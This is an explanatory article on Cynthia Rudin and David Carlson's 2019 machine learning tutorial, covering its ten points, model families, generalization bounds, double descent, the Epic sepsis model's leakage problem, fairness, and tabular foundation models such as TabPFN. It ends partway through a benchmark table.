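# "The Secrets of Machine Learning": Cynthia Rudin and David Carlson's 2019 tutorial

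## What the tutorial is and the terms it uses

Cynthia Rudin and David Carlson's *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is a tutorial on machine learning, the practice of building predictive models from data instead of writing their rules by hand. Rudin and Carlson, both professors at Duke University, wrote it for INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Operations research applies mathematics to decisions such as how to schedule staff, route trucks or stock a warehouse. The tutorial presents ten points that Rudin and Carlson think organizations using machine learning commonly miss.

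### Authors, venue and aim

Rudin directs Duke's Interpretable Machine Learning Lab, which works on areas including healthcare, criminal justice and energy reliability. She says in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that she aims to design predictive models that people can understand. Carlson develops machine learning methods for science, mainly in environmental health, mental health and neuroscience, according to Duke University's *David Carlson*. Joanna Radin is sometimes named by mistake in Carlson's place. She and Rudin wrote a separate essay on black-box models, which Data Skeptic (2020) covered in a podcast episode.

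Rudin and Carlson posted the text on the preprint server arXiv on 4 June 2019. The printed version is a chapter on pages 44 to 72 of *Operations Research & Management Science in the Age of Analytics*, the INFORMS tutorial volume for that year. INFORMS publishes one such book for each of its annual meetings. The chair of the meeting's tutorials invites speakers to turn their talks into chapters. The intended readers are students, faculty and practitioners, according to INFORMS's *Mission and Process*.

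Rudin gave the talk at the 2019 INFORMS annual meeting in Seattle, at 8 a.m. on Monday 21 October. Other tutorials there covered order fulfillment, queues of impatient customers and supply-chain transport. Many people in the room probably knew optimization better than machine learning, which may explain why the chapter presents most learning methods as minimization problems.

Rudin and Carlson open by warning that machine learning tools can make businesses more profitable and patients safer, but in the wrong hands they "can cause (and have caused!) serious harm". The tutorial is meant to help prevent that harm by teaching readers to see past the hype. They add that readers may also learn to tell, fairly quickly, who truly knows machine learning and who only wants to seem knowledgeable.

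### The ten points

In plain words, the ten points are these:

1. Supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers, has at least four main families of models.
2. On many problems almost all methods predict about equally well, with some caveats.
3. Neural networks, models built from stacked layers of simple calculations, are hard to train and often behave strangely in training.
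4. Analysts who do without an interpretable model, one whose reasoning a person can follow, can make bad mistakes.
5. Explanations added afterwards to an opaque model can mislead, and users cannot trust them.
6. An accurate model that is also interpretable nearly always exists, even among neural networks.
7. Fairness, robustness and good decisions do not come by themselves; designers must build them in.
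8. Predicting an outcome is a different task from finding out what causes it.
9. There is method in the design of deep neural networks, but not always.
10. Machine learning cannot do everything.

Rudin and Carlson state some points more strongly in one part of the text than in another. For the second point, they write in the abstract that "almost all" methods perform similarly in "many application domains", but in the section heading they write "all". The sixth point is strongest in the abstract, where they write that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model. In the heading this is "generally possible", and in the body it happens "very often, across many applications". The milder wordings are easier to defend and closer to what they go on to argue.

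### Supervised learning

Most of the tutorial concerns supervised learning, in which an analyst fits a model to examples with known answers and uses it to predict the answers for new cases. The task is called classification when the answer is yes or no, such as whether a patient will have a stroke next year, and regression when the answer is a quantity, such as the price a house will fetch. Despite its name, logistic regression, one of the oldest methods in the field, is mostly used for classification.

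Each example has features and a label. The features, which Rudin and Carlson also call covariates, are the input variables, such as a patient's age, sex and medical history. The label is the answer, here whether the stroke happened. Example *i* is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is the list of features and yᵢ is the label. A model is a function *f* that takes in the features and returns a prediction *f*(xᵢ). A learning algorithm picks one such function from a large class of candidates.

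Training data are the examples the algorithm learns from. Test data are further examples with known answers, which the analyst keeps away from the algorithm to check how well the finished model works on new cases. Doing well on the training data alone proves little, because a program that has stored the sale price of every house sold last year can reproduce all of those prices perfectly and still be unable to estimate the price of a house that has just come on the market.

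To compare models, the analyst needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. For regression, a common choice is the squared loss, (y − *f*(x))². If a model prices a house at $300,000 and it sells for $320,000, the error in thousands of dollars is 20 and the squared loss is 400. Doubling the error would quadruple the loss. For classification, the obvious loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers.

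### The four families

Rudin and Carlson sort the methods of supervised learning by the form of the finished model.

**Logical models** consist of if-then rules. The tutorial's example is a decision tree, small enough to work through by hand, that uses a person's age, number of prior crimes and any juvenile criminal history to predict whether they will be arrested again within two years. The tree predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes. Among people with three or fewer, it predicts no arrest for those 26 or older. For younger people, the prediction depends on the exact number of prior crimes and whether there were juvenile crimes.

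The tree comes from Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, who built it in a newer way. The classical algorithms grow a tree from the top down. They choose the most useful question, divide the data by the answer, and repeat the step within each part, without ever going back, so a poor question near the top stays there and the tree may spend many later questions trying to repair it. Hu and colleagues instead look for the best tree as a whole, the one with the lowest value of

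share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and λ is the price of having one. With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than one training case in a hundred. The search is enormous: with 20 yes-or-no features there are about 9 × 10²⁸ possible trees up to a depth of four. What Hu and colleagues contributed was a set of mathematical bounds that let the computer discard most of these without examining them, and still prove that the tree it returns is the best one.

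**Linear combinations** are models that add up contributions from the features. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results, *f*(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, then predicts one answer if the total is high and the other if it is low. Rudin and Carlson illustrate this with images of handwritten zeros and ones, in which every pixel is a feature. The learned weights are positive down the middle of the image, where a one is drawn, and negative at the left and right, where a zero has its sides. An additive model is a little more flexible because it can apply a separate curve to each feature before adding. The tutorial's example is the ATRIA score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. ATRIA is also a scoring system, a model that adds a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk.

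Boosted trees and random forests belong here too, even though single trees are logical models, because the final prediction is a sum or an average over many trees. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and gives every tree a weight. A random forest averages many different trees.

**Case-based reasoning** predicts from similar past cases, much as an estate agent prices a house from comparable houses nearby. The simplest version, *k*-nearest neighbors, finds the *k* training examples most like the new one and averages their answers. Kernel methods use every training example, with closer ones having more influence. In the most popular form of support vector machine, the influence of case xᵢ on a new case x is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²), a bell-shaped curve centered on xᵢ. The analyst chooses σ, which sets how far that influence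 extends.

**Iterative summarization** is Rudin and Carlson's label for neural networks. A basic network computes several weighted sums of the features and passes each through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results form a layer, and each layer is the input to the next. The last step is another weighted sum, as in logistic regression. A neural network can therefore be thought of as a linear model applied to features learned by its earlier layers, which is why specialists often speak of "representation learning". Some networks have layers designed for a particular kind of data. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over a whole image, so it can detect an edge anywhere in the image. A recurrent network carries information forward from one step of a sequence to the next, which speech and text require.

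The heading refers to "at least" four families, and the boundaries between them are loose, as the decision tree's place in two of them suggests. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave a more detailed list, limited to interpretable models, and matched each kind to the data that suit it. They recommend trees and rule lists for categorical data with complicated interactions, and additive models for continuous measurements with simpler interactions, such as large sets of medical records. Scoring systems are for medicine and criminal justice, where it helps that people can memorize the model. Case-based methods can handle any type of data, and neural networks are for raw inputs such as images.

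### What the families have in common

Many of these methods follow the same basic pattern. The algorithm searches a class of functions for one with a low average loss on the training data, usually with an added penalty for complexity to prevent overfitting, which means fitting chance fluctuations in the data. The methods differ in the class of functions, the loss, the penalty and how they search. Exceptions to this pattern include nearest-neighbor methods, which look up similar cases instead of minimizing anything, and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

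The choice of loss takes some care in classification. Counting mistakes is the natural measure, but a small change to a weight usually leaves the count exactly as it was, so an algorithm that improves a model by following a slope has nothing to follow. Most methods minimize a more convenient quantity in its place. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let the sign of *f*(x) be the prediction. Then y·*f*(x) is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, and the common substitutes are:

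| Method | Loss | Loss when y = +1 and *f*(x) = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting mistakes | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 1 |
| Boosted trees | exp(−y·*f*(x)) | 7.4 |
| Logistic regression | log₂(1 + exp(−y·*f*(x))) | 3.1 |
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − y·*f*(x)) | 3 |

The last column shows each method's loss for a mistake made with some confidence, and boosting's is by far the largest. All three substitute losses are at least as large as the plain count of mistakes, so reducing them tends to reduce mistakes too. For logistic regression, this bound holds only with the logarithm to base 2, which Rudin and Carlson don't mention. With the natural logarithm, the loss is about 0.69 when the model is undecided, which is below 1. Neural networks for yes-or-no questions normally use the cross-entropy loss, which is the same as the logistic loss.

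### One dataset, eight fits

The tutorial's first figure compares the families on a small regression problem with one feature, so each model appears as a line through the same points. The figure shows eight fits: two by nearest neighbors, two by neural networks, and one each by a kernel method, a decision tree, boosted trees and a random forest.

Several of the lines look much alike, though the methods behind them have little in common. This is weak evidence for the tutorial's claim that most methods perform similarly, because the problem has only one feature and the comparison is by eye. Rudin and Carlson cite separate studies when they argue for that claim.

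The figure shows the effect of settings more clearly. With *k* = 1, the nearest-neighbor line goes through every training point and jumps about with each of them. With *k* = 5, it averages over five points at a time and is far steadier. The two neural networks differ only in the non-linear function inside their layers. One uses the hyperbolic tangent, which gives smooth curves, and the other uses the rectified linear unit, max(0, x), which gives straight segments joined at corners. Rudin and Carlson call the two results "completely different". An analyst who tried only one of these networks and disliked the fit could blame neural networks in general for the effect of a single setting. Rudin and Carlson advise that adjusting such settings, called tuning, is often an easier way to get good results than changing to another algorithm.

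### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

The second half of the tutorial uses three more terms throughout. A *black box* is a predictive model that is too complicated for a person to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An *interpretable model* is one that lets a person follow how it reaches each prediction. A *post-hoc explanation* is a separate account, made after training, that approximates what a black box does. It is usually a simpler model fitted to the black box's predictions.

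A model can be called a black box because it is too complex to understand or because it is secret. A short formula is a black box if the company that sells it will not publish it, and a neural network with millions of parameters is one even when every parameter is public. A model's family doesn't determine whether it is a black box, since the rearrest tree is easy to follow but a sum of several hundred trees of the same size is not.

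Rudin and colleagues kept this definition of a black box in 2021 but loosened the one for interpretable models. They defined an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to the field of use, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Under this definition interpretability can be a matter of degree, and they distinguish fully from partially interpretable models. The standard can also vary with the type of data. They usually expect an interpretable model to use few features if the data is tabular, meaning rows and columns in which each feature has its own meaning. They don't expect this for photographs, because a model that used only a handful of pixels would be no easier to understand.

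## Why a model that fits its data can fail on new cases

### Overfitting

Rudin and Carlson illustrate overfitting with the 1-nearest-neighbor model, which fits every training point exactly. For a new case, it repeats the answer stored for the most similar training case, including any part of that answer that was due to chance. If a house sold for $20,000 more than usual because two buyers happened to bid against each other, the model includes that extra $20,000 in its estimate for the house next door.

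Suppose that each sale price is the true value of the house plus random noise with variance σ², and that neighboring houses have the same true value. The 1-nearest-neighbor estimate of a new sale price then has an average squared error of 2σ². Half of this comes from noise in the new price, which no model can predict, and half from noise in the stored price. Averaging five neighbors reduces the second part to σ²/5, so the total falls to 1.2σ². The five-neighbor model therefore predicts new prices better, even though it fits the training data worse. If *k*, the number of neighbors, is much larger, the average includes houses that are not comparable and the model misses real differences, a problem statisticians call underfitting.

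### The Occam's razor bound

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how far the error on training data can be from the error on new cases. Rudin and Carlson present its most basic result, the Occam's razor bound, which takes its name from the idea that the simpler of two equally accurate explanations is better. It applies to a finite set *F* of models, from which the algorithm picks one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training data, every model *f* in *F* satisfies

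TrueRisk(*f*) ≤ EmpRisk(*f*) + √( (log|*F*| + log(1/δ)) / (2*n*) ).

TrueRisk(*f*) is the model's expected loss on a new case, which nobody can compute without knowing the whole distribution. EmpRisk(*f*), the empirical risk, is its average loss on the *n* training examples. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, as it does when the analyst counts mistakes. |*F*| is the number of models in the set, the logarithms are natural, and δ is the chance the analyst accepts of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

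The proof starts with a single model fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the model's true risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε to exp(−2*n*ε²). But the algorithm chooses its model after seeing the data, and among many models a few will look good by luck. The proof therefore adds up the chances for all the models, so the chance that any of them has a gap larger than ε is at most |*F*|·exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.

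With δ = 0.05, the added term has these values:

| Number of models | *n* = 200 | *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.277 | 0.039 |

With a million models and 10,000 examples, the true error rate is at most 2.9 percentage points above the training error, at 95% confidence. With 200 examples the margin is 20.5 points, so a model that is wrong on 10% of its training cases could be wrong on 30% of new ones. Going from a million models to a trillion raises the margin by only about a third, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The first row applies to test data, where the analyst has settled on one model before looking at the data. The margin is smaller with only one model, so a fairly small test set can be a good check.

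These are worst-case limits, and the real gap is often much smaller. If *F* is infinite, as it is for any model with continuous weights, this form of the bound is useless, so theorists replace log|*F*| with another measure of complexity. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

### From the bound to a penalty

An analyst who wants a low true risk can try to make the right-hand side of the bound small. Its first part is small when the model fits the training data well, and its second is small when the set of models is small. Reducing one part tends to increase the other, so most learning algorithms add a complexity penalty to the average training loss. The sum is called the regularized loss. The decision-tree objective, which adds a fixed penalty for each leaf, is one example.

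Penalizing leaves makes sense because the number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of leaves. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are at most 80^(L−1) × 2^L trees with L leaves, so log|*F*| rises by about five with each extra leaf. At *n* = 10,000, the added term is about 0.035 for trees with 5 leaves and 0.112 for trees with 50, so the bigger tree needs a training error nearly eight percentage points lower to have the same guarantee. The bound matches the objective only approximately, since the added term grows with the square root of the number of leaves while the objective adds the same penalty for each leaf. The bound is also too loose to determine the size of that penalty, which analysts usually choose by tuning. For other families of models, Rudin and Carlson suggest a large *k*, network weights close to zero, or a limit on the number of features.

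### The U-shaped curve and double descent

Rudin and Carlson sum up the theory in a drawing. As models become more complex, training error keeps falling, while test error falls and then rises in a U-shaped curve, with the good models at the bottom. Rudin and Carlson add that if a class of functions can fit random noise very well, it is too complex and "we are likely to overfit the data".

This last step is doubtful for neural networks, and evidence against it was already available in 2019. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that convolutional networks could fit images with random labels and yet generalize well when trained on the real ones, as Wilson (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. The set of possible networks is the same in both cases, so a measure of the whole set, such as Rademacher complexity, cannot distinguish training on real labels, where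 the networks generalized, from training on random labels, where they could not. The bounds still hold, but they are upper limits, and for networks this flexible they are too high to be informative.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the U-shaped curve to such models and described a pattern called double descent. They fitted models of growing size to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model was a weighted sum of *N* random features, equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Test error followed the U until it peaked at *N* = 10,000, where the model first had enough weights to fit every training image exactly but could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again and ended up below the bottom of the U.

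The likely reason is that a model at the peak has only just enough freedom to fit the data, which forces its function into a contorted shape. Beyond the peak, infinitely many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smooth function. In a small example with ten data points, models with 40 and 4,000 features both passed through every point, but the larger model's curve was smoother, and its weights had a scaled norm of about 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues later saw similar behavior as training went on and as the training set grew, with a higher peak when more labels were wrong.

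The U-shape still holds for single decision trees, and Belkin and colleagues accept this when they measure complexity by the number of leaves. They obtained a second descent by growing one tree to full size and then averaging more and more full-size trees. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, objected that this plots two different kinds of growth in sequence on one axis. Test error followed a U or leveled off when they varied only the number of leaves, and it fell without rising again when they varied only the number of trees. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees. They found something similar in linear regression. Once there are more features than the *n* examples, the smallest-weights solution is equivalent to an ordinary regression on *n* derived features, so the number of quantities being fitted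 stops growing.

Comesaña Cimadevila (2025), in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise on 500 tuberculosis samples, predicting from their genomes whether they resisted the drug isoniazid. The squared test error of a single tree fell from 0.137 with 2 leaves to 0.107 with 20, then rose to 0.194 with 500. Averaging 50 trees of 100 leaves each, instead of using one, cut the error from 0.136 to 0.097. These results come from one small dataset with a single split into training and test cases, but they support the same practical advice as the larger experiments, which is to limit the size of a lone tree and not worry much about adding trees to a forest.

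### The reply from older theory

Wilson argues that neither double descent nor the fitting of noise requires a new theory, because a bound several decades old already covers them. This bound replaces log|*F*| with log(1/P(*f*)), where P(*f*) is the weight the analyst gives model *f* before seeing the data, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights, P(*f*) = 1/|*F*|, give the tutorial's bound. If simple models get most of the weight instead, a simple model that fits well has a good guarantee even when the set also contains models complex enough to fit noise. The set can be infinite, as long as its members can be listed one by one.

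Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to *x*¹⁵⁰ and a heavier penalty on each higher power. It stays close to a simple curve when the data has a simple pattern, and it bends through every point when the data is pure noise. The penalty favors simple functions without ruling out complex ones.

For a neural network, a convenient choice of P depends on the model's compressed file size. If the model compresses to C bits, log(1/P(*f*)) is at most C·log 2 + 2·log C. The added term for a model that compresses to 1,000 bits is therefore about 0.19 at *n* = 10,000, however many parameters the model had before compression. Wilson cites a 95% confidence bound of 16.6% on the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters.

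Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the method to models that predict the next token (a word or part of one). They treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained GPT-2, a network with 124 million parameters, in a highly compressed form. The bound on its error was 96.41%, compared with an error of 99.99% for random guessing. This is a very weak guarantee, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the uncompressed network was 100%.

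A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents, using a version of the bound that lets each token depend on earlier ones. This gave them far more examples, 1.2 trillion in one dataset. With weights stored at two bits each, the bound was 47.50% for LLaMA2-7B and 58.26% for LLaMA2-70B, both of which were in practical use. The larger model's bound is worse because its file is larger, at roughly 140 billion bits against 14 billion, which raises the added term from about 0.06 to about 0.20. The guarantee covers only new continuations of contexts already in the data, not new contexts.

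Wilson co-wrote both language-model papers, so they are not independent support for the argument, though anyone can check the mathematics. A larger gap is that such a bound can certify a simple model after training but doesn't explain why training produces one. Rudin and Carlson wrote in 2019 that the optimization algorithm, combined with stopping early, acts as an implicit complexity penalty, and that this was "currently not well-understood theoretically". Wilson thinks the optimizer matters less, and cites experiments that got competitive results by drawing weights at random until a set fitted the data. He still calls it an open question why larger networks favor simpler functions. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the full theory of double descent "remains elusive" outside solvable cases such as linear regression. Larger models also don't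 always do better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the shape of the curve depends on the noise, the features, the optimizer and the regularization. The tutorial's drawing therefore needs a qualification for large networks, but its warning about the state of the theory was sound.

### When the data are not i.i.d.

The tutorial's bound assumes i.i.d. data, meaning that the training examples and the cases the model will be used on are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Rudin and Carlson admit that real training data almost never meet this condition, though models typically work if the difference between the training data and the new cases is small. If the difference is large, more data of the same kind will not help, because the bound's added term shrinks towards zero but the guarantee still covers only the population the training data came from.

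One cause is leakage, where information about the answer gets into the features. Rudin and Carlson give the example of a hospital that wants to predict a diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 24 hours ahead. Doctors often start treatment before anyone records the diagnosis, so many patients' records already contain sepsis drugs. A model can then "predict" sepsis from the drugs. This problem doesn't show up in ordinary test data, because those records contain the same drugs. It shows up only when the model is used on patients whom doctors haven't started treating.

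Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in the Epic sepsis model, a product already in wide use. The model is a logistic regression with a complexity penalty to limit overfitting, and it updates each patient's risk score every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

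| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of the model's alerts were right, no better than picking patients at random. Signs of treatment included antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria.

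Leakage may not account for the whole drop. The model also had less information early in a stay, and a blood culture is only indirect evidence that a doctor suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's authors, suspected that some of the health data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic replied that other organizations, with different workflows, had published positive effects on patients. That is possible, since a late alert can still speed up care, but such effects would not make the model an early warning system.

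Epic's sepsis prediction model also illustrates how data can change over time and between places. Epic built it on patient records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. When researchers tested it on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019, it ranked them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in the fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The researchers also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, so the shortfall reflects both the removal of leakage and the change of setting. A later comparison gives clearer evidence that setting matters, because the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people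 with several illnesses, according to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Confounding can also make a model fail on new cases. A confounder is a factor that affects both a feature and the outcome, or is associated with both, so that the two are correlated without one causing the other. Rudin and Carlson describe neural networks for X-rays that relied on writing in the image that indicated the type of equipment, instead of on the patient's body. If one hospital uses a certain machine mainly for its sickest patients, the writing predicts illness there, but it won't at a hospital that uses the machine for everyone.

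Their other case comes from Caruana and colleagues, who noted that pneumonia patients with asthma seemed less likely to die than those without. Hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care more often, and the extra care lowered their risk. The pattern was correct for predicting who would die under the existing rules, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would deny asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk. Rudin and Carlson advise recording the level of care each patient received. When a sample does not match the population, they suggest reweighting or subsampling the data, which works only if the analyst knows how the two differ. An interpretable model can make these problems easier to notice.

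### Thresholds, calibration and fairness

A model can also generalize perfectly and still be the wrong one to use if the loss does not measure what its users care about. Rudin and Carlson imagine a cancer test that flags 99% of people who have the disease and 1% of those who do not. If 0.5% of the population is ill, then among 100,000 people the test finds 495 of the 500 cases and raises 995 false alarms. It classifies 99,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. A rule that declares everyone healthy has a higher accuracy, 99.5%, but finds none of the 500 cases.

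The useless rule has higher accuracy because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed cancer is M times as bad, the test's errors add up to 5M + 995 and the rule's to 500M, so the test is better once M is slightly more than 2. The same reasoning sets the threshold, the score above which a model flags a case. Flagging someone whose probability of illness is *p* is worthwhile when *p*·M is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/(1 + M). With M = 99, the threshold is 1%. Measures such as the AUROC do not depend on a threshold, which helps in comparing models, but a hospital cannot use them to choose its threshold.

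This calculation needs calibrated probabilities. If a model is calibrated, then among the cases to which it gives, for example, a 90% chance, about 90% turn out positive. Rudin and Carlson trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on images of digits after shuffling a fifth of the labels, and none of the three was well calibrated. Analysts can correct the probabilities after training by comparing them with the outcomes in extra held-out data, but they have to add this step themselves.

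Fairness needs the same deliberate attention, because a model trained on biased past decisions will reproduce the bias. Rudin and Carlson mention a hiring algorithm that ranked résumés with a gender bias. They list several definitions of fairness, including recommending men and women in equal shares and having similar false positive rates across groups, and they argue that designers must enforce the chosen definition during training. That requirement is too strict for some definitions, because a separate threshold for each group can equalize false positive rates after training, although two people with the same score may then get different decisions. Designers still have to choose a definition first, and there is no general agreement on which one is right.

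## Choosing a model, and when neural networks win

### The claim and the reasons for it

The second of the tutorial's ten points is that the choice among the four families usually matters less than people expect. Rudin and Carlson say this holds when the analyst tunes each method properly and the features are meaningful on their own, as age, sex and blood pressure are. Neural networks have a real advantage on raw measurements, such as the pixels of a photograph or the time points of a sound recording, and in 2019 they also had the best results on several language tasks.

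Rudin and Carlson's reasons why neural networks win mostly concern images. A single pixel means almost nothing alone, neighboring pixels are closely related, and changing even a few can produce a picture that would never occur in nature. Photographs are complicated, but they all contain edges and textures, so a convolutional network can apply the same filter everywhere and build more complex features from the results. A table of patient data has no such repetition. Its columns could be in any order, and there is no reason to expect a filter that works on age and weight to work on blood pressure and income. Rudin and Carlson therefore see no clear reason why extra learned features would help with such data.

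They also distrust "bake-off" contests between algorithms. One researcher's extra tuning can outweigh the difference between two methods, and a small lead may not carry over to practical use, where the data often differ from the test data.

### The recipe

Rudin and Carlson advise trying several algorithms. If the algorithms perform about equally well after tuning, the analyst should take the simplest or most meaningful model, study it, and build knowledge of the subject into the next version. If performance differs widely or the data are raw, a neural network may be the better choice, and the analyst may be able to download one already trained on a similar problem.

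Rudin and Carlson don't say how close two models must be to count as equal. The size of the test set gives a rough idea. An error rate of 10% measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two models case by case gives a more precise answer.

The standard technique for tuning is cross-validation. The analyst divides the training data into, for example, five parts, trains on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. Rudin and Carlson warn that this becomes extremely difficult with five or six settings. Ten values for each of six settings make a million combinations, which would take five million training runs. Analysts can avoid most of that work by trying only some of the combinations. In one of the 2026 benchmarks described below,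 researchers tried 25 random combinations for each conventional method. In another, they ran at most 50 trials, using earlier results to choose the next combination.

More data, cleaner data or knowledge of the subject can often help more than a new algorithm. That knowledge can make up for scarce data and make a model much simpler.

Neural networks come late in the recipe because they are hard to train. The training loss for logistic regression has a single valley, so any sensible method finds the bottom, but the loss for a deep network has many. The usual algorithms estimate the slope from a small batch of examples, take a short step downhill, and repeat. The result depends on the random starting weights, the batch size, the step size, and how the step size shrinks over time. Two networks that fit the training data equally well may perform differently on new cases. Rudin and Carlson add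 that a company's boast of "doing deep learning" may be a sign of careless statistics.

Pretraining avoids part of this difficulty. Developers first train a network on a large dataset, such as a million labeled photographs, and then train it briefly on the smaller dataset they care about. Rudin and Carlson call this "absolutely critical" to the expert-level results that networks had reached on eye scans and mammograms, where labeled images are scarce. In 2019 they recommended it for raw data. Pretraining has since spread to ordinary tables, which is the main reason this part of the tutorial needs revising.

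### Two of the studies behind the claim

The tutorial cites four studies, two of them co-written by Rudin, as evidence that different methods perform about equally well. One of Rudin's two, *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015), used records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 American states in 1994 to try to predict who would be arrested again within three years. The study tested six versions of the question, from an arrest for any crime to an arrest for a fatal offense, which applied to only 0.7% of the prisoners. Every method received the same 48 yes-or-no features on age, sex, criminal history, substance abuse and time in prison.

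Zeng and colleagues compared nine methods, training each with 19 weightings of missed offenders against false alarms. They held back a third of the prisoners for testing. Support vector machines, boosted trees and a penalized logistic regression were equally accurate across the range of weightings. Standard decision trees, grown from the top down, did worse.

This is good evidence that several strong methods perform about equally well on one kind of data. It can't show that neural networks do too, because none of the nine methods was a neural network. The yes-or-no coding may also have helped the simpler methods match the others. When Zeng and colleagues restored the continuous features, most results barely changed, but the support vector machine improved by 7.7% on fatal offenses.

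The other study supports the advice on data more than it supports the tie. In *Population-Level Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes using Claims Data*, Razavian, Blecker and colleagues (2015) used the insurance records of about 4 million people. They began with some 42,000 variables and reduced them to about 1,000, according to *Significant EHR Feature-Driven T2D Inference*. Logistic regression, a very old type of model, reached an AUROC of 0.80 with about 900 of these variables, against 0.75 for the conventional risk factors. The improvement came from using far more information about each patient.

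### Neural networks that the user does not train

For some years, research on tabular data went further than the tutorial and found that neural networks did worse than tree-based models. In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published "Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?" Grinsztajn has since joined the team that develops TabPFN, one of the neural networks that later outperformed tree-based models.

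TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many tables. To make predictions on a new table, it takes that table's training rows as input. Its developers pretrain it on artificial tables that they generate with many kinds of relationships between features and answers. They hide some of the answers and adjust the network's weights until it predicts them well. This pretraining takes a great deal of computing, but the developers do it only once.

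The user then supplies a table of cases with known answers, together with the new cases. The network processes both, and its weights stay as they were. For a yes-or-no question, its last step amounts to a weighted vote among the training rows:

P(yes for new case x) = w₁(x)·y₁ + w₂(x)·y₂ + … + wₙ(x)·yₙ,

where yᵢ is 1 if row *i* has the answer yes and 0 otherwise, and the weights wᵢ(x) add up to 1. A nearest-neighbor model has the same form, with a weight of 1/*k* for the *k* closest rows and 0 for all others. The difference is in how the method sets the weights. Nearest neighbors uses a fixed measure of distance, while TabPFN computes the weights with a large network that takes the whole table into account. By default it averages eight such predictions, each made with the table arranged differently.

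The user therefore does not have to choose starting weights, step sizes or batch sizes, so the tutorial's main practical objection to neural networks does not apply. The objection that nobody can follow the model's reasoning still does. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's own report on its September release, describes a network with 220 million parameters that accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features. Above 128,000 rows, the computing time grows with the square of the number of rows.

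### What the benchmarks show

TabArena, a public leaderboard that began in 2025, covers 51 i.i.d. datasets with 500 to 100,000 training rows each. At launch, boosted trees were still strong, conventional neural networks had caught up when given enough tuning time, and foundation models did best on the smaller datasets. By September 2026, the top ten were all either foundation models or automated systems that tune and combine many models.

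The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. A method gains points when it beats another on a dataset, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten times out of eleven. These are some of the ratings that Prior Labs reports:

| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned, several versions combined |
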